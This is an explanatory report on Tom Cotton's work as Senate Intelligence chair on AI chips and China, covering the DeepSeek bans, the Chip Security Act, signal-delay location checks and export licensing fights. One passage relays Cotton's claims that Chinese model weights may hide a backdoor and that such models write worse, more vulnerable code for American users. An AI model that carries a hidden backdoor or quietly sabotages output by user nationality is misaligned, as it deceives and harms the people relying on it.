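# Tom Cotton as Senate Intelligence chair: AI chips and China, 2025–2026

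## Cotton's office, his view of the AI race with China, and DeepSeek

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, has since January 2025 chaired the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the country's spy agencies. He has used the post to argue that the United States is in an AI race with China and has to stay ahead. He wants to keep advanced AI chips out of Chinese hands and Chinese AI models off American government systems. His committee can write law on which models the intelligence agencies may use, but it has no such authority over chip exports, so Cotton has had to pursue export limits through bills that another committee handles and nonbinding letters to officials.

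Cotton's office was already calling him chairman on January 25, 2025, in *Chairman Cotton Statement on CIA Findings on Covid Origins* (2025). His chairmanship should end in January 2027. Arkansas voters re-elected him over the Democrat Hallie Shoffner on November 3, 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Republican Tom Cotton wins reelection to U.S. Senate from Arkansas*), but CBS News projected the same night that his party had lost the Senate (2026, *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*). Democrats take over Congress in January (Reed and Freeman, 2026, *Democratic leaders outline agenda after sweeping Congress in midterms*), and a Democrat will replace Cotton as chair because the majority party chooses the committee chairs.

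### What the chair can and cannot do

The Senate set up the committee in 1976, after investigators had exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. It oversees the intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that include the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and its members see secret material that most of Congress does not. The chair calls and runs the hearings. At the yearly hearing on worldwide threats in March 2026, Cotton gave each senator one seven-minute round and scheduled a closed session, where witnesses can discuss what they may not say in public (Rev, 2026, *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26*). The committee also questions the president's nominees for senior intelligence posts. In January 2026 it heard Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, the nominee for NSA director, after the Armed Services Committee had done so (SWARK Today, 2026, *Chairman Cotton's Opening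 Remarks for Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd's Confirmation Hearing*).

The committee's most powerful instrument is the Intelligence Authorization Act, the yearly bill that authorises the agencies' funds and sets rules for them. For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked for $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, and the committee put its detailed funding decisions in a classified annex. The annex's schedule of sums has the force of law once the bill passes, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The report also contains pages of instructions for agencies to produce studies, briefings and strategies. Agencies must follow such instructions. In the *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026, the Senate and House intelligence committees wrote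 that the executive branch "shall comply" with the directions in both committees' reports.

That statement also shows a limit on the chair's power. Cotton's committee had to negotiate the 2026 text with its House counterpart, and Congress then passed the result as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill. Most Senate chairs also need the agreement of the senior minority member or a committee vote to issue a subpoena, though the details vary, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *Democrats Flip the Senate*.

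A chair can also write to officials. Such a letter has no legal force, but an agency head whose budget passes through the committee has good reason to answer it. Cotton sent his main letters on AI to the White House budget office and the Commerce Department, where his committee has much less influence.

The Commerce Department matters most for chips because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, the rules that ban sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence to do so. The Senate Banking Committee oversees those rules and handles bills to change them. Cotton has therefore acted on chips as a sponsor and a critic, introducing the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips, and pressing Commerce by letter. His committee can influence licensing only indirectly. Its 2027 bill would have the Director of National Intelligence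 analyse the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before Commerce licensed it, but Commerce would still make the decision.

### Why the chips matter and how a licence works

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. This takes so much simple arithmetic that developers spread it over thousands of processors, which work in parallel and exchange results at high speed. Answering users' questions also takes chips, and a popular model can need a great many. A country short of advanced AI chips can therefore fall behind, with its laboratories training fewer and smaller models and its companies serving fewer customers. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of these chips, and factories in Taiwan manufacture them.

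BIS controls chip exports by technical performance and destination. If a chip exceeds the limits, the exporter must apply for a licence before sending it to China and certain other places, stating the product, quantity, buyer and intended use. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and then grants the licence, attaches conditions or refuses. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and bodies to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence.

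All of this happens before the chip is exported. Afterwards, BIS has few ways of noticing that a buyer in a permitted country has passed the chip on to someone in a forbidden one. The industry calls this diversion, and smuggling is its deliberate form. Cotton has wanted both tighter rules and better enforcement of the existing ones. These are separate positions, since a person could favour better enforcement while thinking the rules too strict.

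### Cotton's argument about China

Cotton starts from the view that China is "actively working to replace the United States as the world's dominant superpower", as he said when opening the worldwide-threats hearing of March 2025. In *Senate Intelligence Committee Chairman Cotton's Opening Remarks as Delivered* (2025), he cited as evidence China's military and nuclear build-up, its help for Russia under sanctions, its weapons in orbit and its tolerance of companies that feed the fentanyl trade. His book *Seven Things You Can't Say About China*, published that February, makes the case against Beijing at length.

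AI was not on the list. Cotton left it out again in his opening remarks in March 2026, when he named China among the remaining threats but spent most of his time on Iran, Venezuela and the reform of the agencies. This is a little surprising, since the agencies' threat assessment that day called AI a "defining technology", as Defense One (2026) reported in *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*. A resolution and a handful of letters are better guides to his thinking on AI than these two speeches.

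The November 2025 resolution opposes selling advanced AI chips to China. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, wrote it, and Cotton and two other senators co-sponsored it. According to Roll Call, its text ties American dominance in AI to advantages in military power, wealth, science and diplomatic influence. Cotton said in the announcement that the country "must do everything to protect American AI dominance". If China wants to displace the United States, as Cotton believes, these advantages are a strong reason not to share the technology with it.

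But that alone would not justify chip controls, which make sense only if China cannot readily get good chips some other way. According to the resolution, China has invested more than $200 billion since 2014 in making its own chips but still struggles to produce advanced ones, so it depends on smuggling or legal exports from the United States. This premise could change more easily than the resolution's others, because it describes the state of an industry at a particular date.

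In July 2026 Cotton made a fuller version of the argument in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, published by his office as *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026). By then he was worried about more than who builds the most capable model. Chinese companies were releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and American businesses were adopting them as a cheap "good enough" alternative. Cotton cited an Airbnb chatbot that runs on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a coding agent from the American company Cursor built on Kimi, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write military software. He also cited an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but he attributed it only to "one report", and it is not clear whether the estimate counts start-ups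 that use such a model for one small task.

On this view, the United States can lead at the frontier and still lose the power to set "standards, norms, and dependencies", because that power goes to whoever supplies the models the world builds on. Cotton asked Lutnick for strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, wider bans on Chinese models in government work, and active support for open American models that could compete with the Chinese ones on price. He has also looked for leaks of knowledge, and in January 2026 he and ten other Republican senators urged the energy secretary to act against Chinese nationals in the national laboratories, whose presence they said was compromising American AI innovation (*Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026).

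The parts of the July programme address different problems. Chip controls can slow the training of Chinese models and limit how many customers Chinese companies serve from their own data centres, which is a reason Cotton gave for them. They cannot restrict the use of a model that is already public. Once Moonshot AI has released Kimi, an American company can run it on American chips in the United States. This is presumably why Cotton also wanted bans and domestic rivals.

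The most serious argument against Cotton is that, although China is a rival, controls on chip exports won't have the effect he wants. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Advocates say Chinese developers will build AI with or without American chips. If they use American ones, they write their software for American hardware, their money helps fund the next generation of it, and Washington could cut off the supply in a crisis. On this view, a ban would give the whole Chinese market to domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, which would gain guaranteed customers, income and practical experience from seeing their products used. The United States would delay China by a few years but create a permanent competitor and lose its leverage.

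The resolution that Cotton co-sponsored offers a partial reply. According to the resolution, China began its push to make its own chips more than a decade ago, well before Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Beijing was trying to escape its dependence on American technology while it could still buy that technology freely, and there is little reason to think that renewed sales would persuade it to stop. Cotton's July 2026 letter suggests another answer. He likes using dependence as a tool, but he wants the world's customers to depend on American models, and every advanced chip sold to China helps a Chinese company compete for those customers.

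Neither point settles the matter. A government determined to make its own chips can still make them faster when its companies have no alternative, and the case for Cotton's trade-off depends on how much faster. It looks good if controls bring a competitive Chinese chip forward by about a year, but bad if they bring it forward by ten.

### DeepSeek

Three weeks into January 2025, as Cotton was taking over the committee, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, which became the most famous piece of evidence in this dispute. R1 is a model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Anyone could download its weights or use it through a free chatbot app. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, said that R1 matched OpenAI's models, reportedly at a small fraction of the cost, and panicked investors sold Nvidia and other technology shares, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

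DeepSeek also alarmed Washington, because export controls rest on the idea that a shortage of chips holds China back, and a Chinese company appeared to have caught up without many of them. Bloomberg Government (2025), in *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, found senators unsure what to make of the model. Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democratic vice chairman of Cotton's committee, wondered whether it was as good as DeepSeek claimed, and said he had ideas for changing the export rules. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, thought China might be lying about it, but also that an open model could be good news because American companies could build on it. Lutnick, then awaiting confirmation as commerce secretary, accused DeepSeek of stealing American technology.

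R1 was weaker evidence against the controls than it first seemed. DeepSeek had trained the model underneath it on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 limits, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until Washington tightened them a year later. One could equally conclude that the first rules were too loose. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House committee on competition with China, drew roughly that conclusion on January 30. In their *Letter to NSA Waltz Calling For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), they asked the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to consider controls on the chips that DeepSeek relied on and to strengthen controls on shipments through countries with a high risk of diversion.

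On February 21, 2025, Cotton wrote about DeepSeek's data risks to Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies. The letter, which Cotton's office released as *Chairman Cotton to Director Vought* (2025), does not mention chips. He argued that federal employees who typed their work into DeepSeek would "almost certainly" be giving government data and early knowledge of American policy to the Chinese Communist Party, because Chinese law requires companies to hand over whatever the intelligence services ask for. He added that DeepSeek guarded its data badly, because a security firm had found a database open to the public with users' chat histories in it. He also noted that India and South Korea had already barred the tool from government use.

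He urged Vought to impose an immediate, government-wide ban on DeepSeek and every other AI tool developed in China. He ended by formally requesting only copies of any existing guidance or restrictions.

The argument is strong against the DeepSeek app, which sends what users type to the company's servers. It is much weaker against the downloaded model, which an agency could run on its own computers without sending anything to China. Cotton's letter of July 2026 gives other reasons for concern about the model. He wrote that someone may have hidden a backdoor in the weights and that an audit offers only limited assurance of finding it. He also asserted that Chinese models produce worse and more vulnerable code when the user is American. These claims concern the model itself, so they apply wherever it runs, but they are harder to prove than the existence of a Chinese data law.

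### From one banned app to a list of companies

Congress gave Cotton part of what he had asked Vought for. The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the NDAA, includes section 6604, "Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025).

Section 6604 requires the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines that require the removal of DeepSeek and any successor from the intelligence community's systems and related ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The first version was due within 60 days, by mid-February 2026. There are exceptions for national security purposes and for research if the agency limits the risk, according to *National Defense Authorization Act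 for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Such an exception is hard to avoid because agencies have to be able to run a Chinese model to learn what it can do.

The same NDAA set a broader ban for the Defense Department. Section 1532 covers DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, as well as AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general, and allows case-by-case waivers. This is closer to the country-of-origin rule Cotton had proposed to Vought than anything in his own committee's part of the law.

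It is difficult to say how much of section 6604 is Cotton's doing. His committee helped write the act, and the section matches a position he had taken publicly ten months earlier. But two committees negotiated the text, and when the Senate passed the act, he praised other measures, which would reform the intelligence director's office, ban contracts with Chinese military companies, improve security at CIA sites and address the threat from China to American food supplies. DeepSeek appears in neither his remarks nor the list of highlights below them in *Cotton, Warner Statements on Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025).

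Section 612 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill Cotton reported from his committee on May 20, 2026, would broaden the main definition in section 6604. The definition would still include DeepSeek, but it would also cover any product or service from a Chinese entity on any of three government lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list of companies tied to China's military industry, and the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. A rule that names one product quickly becomes outdated when new Chinese models appear every few months. The bill would also replace "DeepSeek" in the section's heading with "products and services from people's republic of China".

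The change would cover any equipment or software that a listed company sells, not only AI. But the removal rule would not apply to a Chinese AI company that is on none of the lists, however good its models were, so whether it covered Qwen or Kimi would depend on whether Alibaba or Moonshot AI was listed at the time. The definition also depends on who supplies the product, so it does not clearly cover a coding tool that an American company has built on Chinese weights, the case that troubled Cotton in July.

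A second part of section 612 would extend an FBI purchasing rule to every intelligence agency. Since 2022 the FBI has had to complete a security assessment before it buys certain Chinese information and communication technology. A product can be covered even if its maker is not on a list, for instance if it comes from a company with some connection to the Chinese government. An agency that completed the assessment could still buy the product.

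If enacted, section 612 will bind only the intelligence agencies and the systems connected with their work. Cotton was still seeking a general rule from the executive branch when he wrote to Lutnick, two months after the committee reported the bill and seventeen months after his letter to Vought. He asked Lutnick to extend the existing bans on DeepSeek to additional Chinese models and to prohibit contractors across the whole government from using them. He acknowledged that the Defense Department already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek and that other agencies had blocked it internally.

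## The Chip Security Act: how exported chips would be tracked

Cotton's Chip Security Act deals with the chips that Chinese companies use to train their models, which bans on the models don't address. Introduced on May 8, 2025, it would require the Commerce Department to set up ways of checking where advanced AI chips go after they leave the United States. It was not law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the yearly defence bill, probably in a looser form than Cotton wrote.

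### What Cotton's bill would require

The Senate's *Chip Security Act* (S. 1705, 2025) identifies the chips it covers by their classification numbers in the export rules. Numbers 3A090 and 4A090 cover AI chips above certain performance limits and the computers that contain them. Two more, 3A001.z and 4A003.z, cover products that BIS classifies elsewhere but that exceed the same limits. The bill also covers any successor or "substantially similar" number, so Commerce could not narrow its scope just by renumbering. But if BIS raised the performance limits, chips that fell below the new ones would not be tracked.

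The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip, meaning some way to check that the chip is where its exporter said it would be. A chip would need this before it could be exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would therefore not apply to chips already abroad until they were re-exported or transferred.

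The bill allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware or something physical. Commerce would have to choose one that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Since companies take years to design a chip, this requirement in effect rules out a new circuit and favours an update to the chips they already make.

The same 180-day deadline applies to a reporting duty. Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export covered chips would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been subject to tampering or attempted tampering, including attempts to fool the location check. The duty would not require exporters to look for this information, which location verification is supposed to supply. An exporter that never asked questions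 would otherwise seldom have anything to report.

The bill would also allow, but not require, BIS to record each chip's location and current user and to make licence holders provide this information.

Commerce and the Defense Department would also have a year from enactment to study stronger measures, including protection against tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computing job a chip is doing) and ways to change how an illicitly acquired chip functions. They would have to assess what each measure would cost, whether it would slow the chip down or create new vulnerabilities, and how much an adversary would have to spend to defeat it at scale. Within two years of finishing the study, Commerce would have to require any measures it found appropriate. Cotton's office said in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025)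 that the longer timeline allows for the years it takes to develop the next generation of chips.

Cotton also presented the bill as a way to sell more chips abroad. According to its opening section, tracking could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partner countries. Cotton said that with these measures "we can continue to expand access to U.S. technology". This fits his opposition to selling chips to China, since the extra buyers would be in other countries. The bill would not itself loosen any export controls. It would only require the Commerce Department to send Congress any recommendations it had for doing so in a series of yearly reports.

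### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

The best-known way to verify a chip's location is to send the chip a message over the internet and time its reply. The delay figures in the following example are made up.

A trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the signed reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sent its message. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message and the reply together can therefore have covered at most 1,500 kilometres, and the chip is at most half of that, 750 kilometres, from the server. In general:

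maximum distance in km = 300 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. This chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

The chip is probably much closer than 750 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. But the reply does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, since Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, is also well inside the circle. Using servers in other cities would add more circles, and the chip would have to be where they all overlap.

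A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but this makes the chip look further from Singapore, which doesn't help someone trying to hide it in Shenzhen. Hiding it would take a faster reply, which is impossible because signals can't travel faster than light. A slow reply proves very little, since it might come from Shenzhen or from a Malaysian data centre with a bad connection. The test can therefore show that a chip is where it should be, but not that it has been smuggled, and somebody has to follow up the chips whose location it can't confirm.

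This works only if the right chip is answering. Without the signature, a smuggler could send the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to reply for it. If each chip has its own key, the server can tell which chip signed the reply, and because the number is new each time, an old answer can't be reused. The computer in Singapore could forward the message to the real chip in Shenzhen, but the extra distance would lengthen the delay. The smuggler's remaining option is to extract the key from the chip and leave a copy in Singapore, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key.

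Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing time on chips in Malaysia without moving them. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, addresses this practice.

### The House committee's version

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House companion, H.R. 3447. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally had the same 180-day rule as Cotton's bill, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a considerably different text on March 26, 2026. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes its main provisions at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

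| | S. 1705 as introduced | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first rule | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What the rule demands | A mechanism that verifies the chip's location | A mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| What an exporter or other responsible party must report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip |
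| Study of stronger measures | Due within one year | Due within two years |
| Adoption of those measures | Commerce must require the ones it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The definition of a chip security mechanism accounts for much of the difference. In the House text, it includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's approved site. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, and Commerce would choose. Checking a chip's location by signal is only one of them, so Commerce could satisfy the law without requiring it.

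The House text also requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". A company could argue that signal checks are impractical and that an audit is the most the department can reasonably require. The department could still write a strict rule under this wording, but it could easily write a weak one if it preferred to.

The House version is stricter in one respect, however. Cotton's text would require an exporter to report a problem when it learns of one, while the House text would require a report to BIS when the mechanism cannot rule out a problem after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. This suits a method that can show a chip has not been diverted but cannot prove that it has, because a chip that stopped responding would eventually have to be reported.

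The House text also has a narrower reporting rule, which covers chips that have gone to a "destination of concern". A chip licensed for Singapore that turned up in Malaysia would trigger Cotton's reporting rule, but not necessarily the House one.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes three kinds of check in the bill: facility inspections, company attestations and location signals. It calls location signals the toughest option.

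An inspection requires no change to the chip. Someone visits the data centre, counts the processors and compares their serial numbers with the export records. Inspectors can also find things a signal would miss, such as servers still in their crates. But an inspection only shows where the chips were on the day of the visit, and a large site may hold tens of thousands of them. An attestation is only the customer's statement that the chips are where they should be. It costs almost nothing and may make a customer who lies easier to prosecute. But it is a very weak way to detect smuggling, because a smuggler who has already deceived the exporter about the destination can sign another false statement. A rule that relied on attestations alone would add little to the present system.

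### Is tracking feasible?

The chip industry has objected mainly on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the House bill, gives a different account. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could build the safeguards. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". The claim rests on Foster's word, and he is promoting the bill. He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

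Better evidence comes from Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia announced in December 2025 and already offers. It lets customers monitor their chips across different data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. At the time, Nvidia would not elaborate to Reuters on whether the software could prevent smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as using server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised locations, roughly the principle of the Singapore example.

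On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI computing power. Nvidia described the software as a secure way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the processors Nvidia sells for AI. Nvidia said it would also continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

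After this it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general, since a company would not impose a tool on a whole class of customers if it thought the tool could not work. The "untested" part of the objection is stronger. Running software at a cooperative customer's data centre is easier than getting accurate information from a chip whose owner wants to deceive you, and Nvidia has not shown how well Fleet Intelligence would work against such an owner. The objection is weaker against the House text, because on-site audits are not a new technology.

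Nvidia's policy is no substitute for the bill, either. It applies to foreign neoclouds rather than all foreign buyers, Nvidia can abandon it at any time, and it would not bind AMD or any other chipmaker. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### Back doors, lost sales and slow deadlines

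Another worry is that hackers could exploit a flaw in the tracking code to reach a customer's systems through the chip's connection to an outside server. Foreign buyers might also suspect that Washington could spy on their work or switch their chips off. If enough of them did, they would look for another supplier, which would undermine the bill's aim of having the world build its AI on American technology. An unsigned summary on congress.wiki lists surveillance and a market backlash among the bill's risks, along with compliance costs that would burden smaller firms most.

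The location check gives little reason for this. A chip can sign a random number without revealing anything about its owner's data, and neither version of the bill orders a remote off switch. The later study gives more reason for it. S. 1705 would require Commerce to examine ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could well include disabling them. If Washington can disable a chip after a theft, it can also do so at other times. Cotton's bill would require Commerce to weigh new vulnerabilities first and "prioritize confidentiality" in any later requirements, but a foreign government would still have to trust Commerce's judgement on both.

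Cotton responds to concerns about lost sales by arguing that tracking would open markets, because Washington could approve larger shipments if it could check where they went. This is plausible for countries that now face tight limits because of fears of diversion. It is less plausible for buyers who can already get the chips easily, since tracking would only be a nuisance to them. The argument also depends on the Commerce Department loosening its rules, which the bill leaves to the department.

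Rehman makes the opposite criticism, that the bill is too slow and too easy to evade. If inspections are only "periodic", a customer may know when to expect them and can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, like those of nuclear inspectors. The House text allows two years for the study and another two for any rule based on it, so the stronger protections might not arrive until four years after enactment. Rehman expects AI to advance too quickly for that.

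The point about inspections is good, but Commerce could address it in its rule. Periodic audits can still be unannounced, and the quoted text doesn't require BIS to give notice of the date. The deadlines are upper limits, as Rehman acknowledges, so the department could act sooner. Both replies assume that the department wants to do more than the law requires.

Foster also seems to think the bill is too modest. He has said he will introduce stricter legislation in the new year under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect.

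### The path into the defence bill

S. 1705 went to the Senate Banking Committee on the day Cotton introduced it. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, lists five Republican co-sponsors (Jim Banks, Josh Hawley, Cynthia Lummis, David McCormick and Pete Ricketts) and three Democratic co-sponsors (Chris Coons, Maggie Hassan and Brian Schatz). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, has also endorsed the bill, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

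The annual defence bill (NDAA) offered a way to pass the Chip Security Act without a separate Senate vote. By mid-July 2026 there was a move to add it to the bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which concern chip sales and chipmaking equipment. Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

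They also needed approval from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee. On December 3 Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three, and only Scott's approval was missing, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

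As of December 4, the final text of the NDAA had not been released, and neither chamber had voted on it. The version of the Chip Security Act it will include is therefore unconfirmed, but it seems likely to resemble the House committee's. Faisal describes the measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", and in November MIT Technology Review listed inspections and attestations as alternatives to signals. Cotton's original text does not offer these alternatives. If the president signs the NDAA in late December, Cotton's wording would require Commerce to issue its first rule by late June, while the House committee's would give it until late December 2027.

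## Chip sales to China and the dispute with the Commerce Department

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that reach China illegally. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration licensed Nvidia and AMD to sell some AI chips to China, and Cotton objected less strongly to these sales than to smuggling. He co-sponsored several bills that would limit them but rarely criticised the president for allowing them. He wrote repeatedly to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about smuggling, and in November 2026 he accused Lutnick of ignoring his letters.

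### The H20 and the GAIN AI Act

In 2025 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed the decision in July. The White House confirmed in August that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308, according to Axios' *Trump draws GOP criticism on Nvidia AI chip deal* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, questioned the legal basis for the arrangement and warned against giving the government an incentive to grant licences. Democratic senators including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren had already criticised the H20 decision, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025).

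Cotton does not appear to have commented publicly. Most Republicans who favour a hard line on China were just as careful that summer, and Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) describes them as raising concerns without challenging the president.

The GAIN AI Act, a bill from the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would require companies seeking a licence to export advanced AI chips to China or another "country of concern" to certify that American buyers had priority. It would not ban any sale outright. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, told Axios that Congress could use the bill to regain some control over exports without going against Trump's H20 policy.

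Cotton endorsed the bill in September 2025 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025). The Senate passed a version of it on October 9 as part of the annual defence bill (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China*, 2025), so a senator's vote that night reveals little about his view of the chip provision. On November 6, Banks introduced the bill separately as the *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025*, with Cotton as an original co-sponsor (U.S. Congress, 2025). Nvidia objected that the measure would "solve a problem that does not exist" (Roll Call, *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*). The final defence act did not include it.

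Also on November 6, Cotton and Chris Coons announced a nonbinding resolution on American dominance in AI, co-sponsored by Amy Klobuchar, Dave McCormick, Roger Wicker and Jeanne Shaheen. In it, the senators applaud efforts to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, urge the government to continue them, and ask it to give American companies priority over Chinese ones for the best chips. They also endorse the White House's AI Action Plan, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025). The resolution matched Trump's position at the time. Roll Call reported that days earlier Trump had told CBS he would not let China buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, after previously saying he was considering it.

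### The SAFE Chips Act and the H200

Cotton went further on December 4, 2025, when he co-sponsored the SAFE Chips Act, introduced by Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Coons. For at least 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licences to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any chip more powerful than those it was already licensing for them. After that, it could change the limits if it briefed Congress 30 days beforehand. Cotton said the bill would "codify current administration policy" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act*, 2025). The Jerusalem Post described it as a rare attempt, led partly by Trump's own party, to stop him relaxing the rules further. Both descriptions are accurate, because the bill would have written Trump's limits into law and so stopped him from loosening them until about the middle of 2028.

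Four days later Trump loosened the export restrictions, saying Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to "approved customers" in China if the United States received a 25 per cent cut, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump greenlights Nvidia AI chip sales to China prompting security alarms*. The SAFE Chips Act would have forbidden these sales had it been law.

The next day, Mark Warner, the vice chairman of Cotton's committee, criticised the administration's "haphazard and transactional approach to export policy" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*, 2025). Cotton does not appear to have made a statement then or in January 2026, when the administration issued the rule formally allowing the sales. Matt Pottinger, a former Trump adviser, told Congress that month that the H200 would "supercharge Beijing's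 military modernization", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

After Cotton referred to "current administration policy," that policy changed to allow H200 sales. A bill that banned only chips above the level "currently licensed" might no longer stop those sales, depending on the date Congress used as the baseline.

The AI Overwatch Act would instead give Congress a say in individual sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025. The administration would have to notify Congress before selling an adversary any chip at least as capable as the H20, much as it does for arms sales (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). Cotton co-sponsored the Senate version, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in late April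 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). In July Banks got the Act into the Senate's defence bill, which Cotton's other main committee, Armed Services, had written. Banks said it would "reinforce President Trump's policy" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

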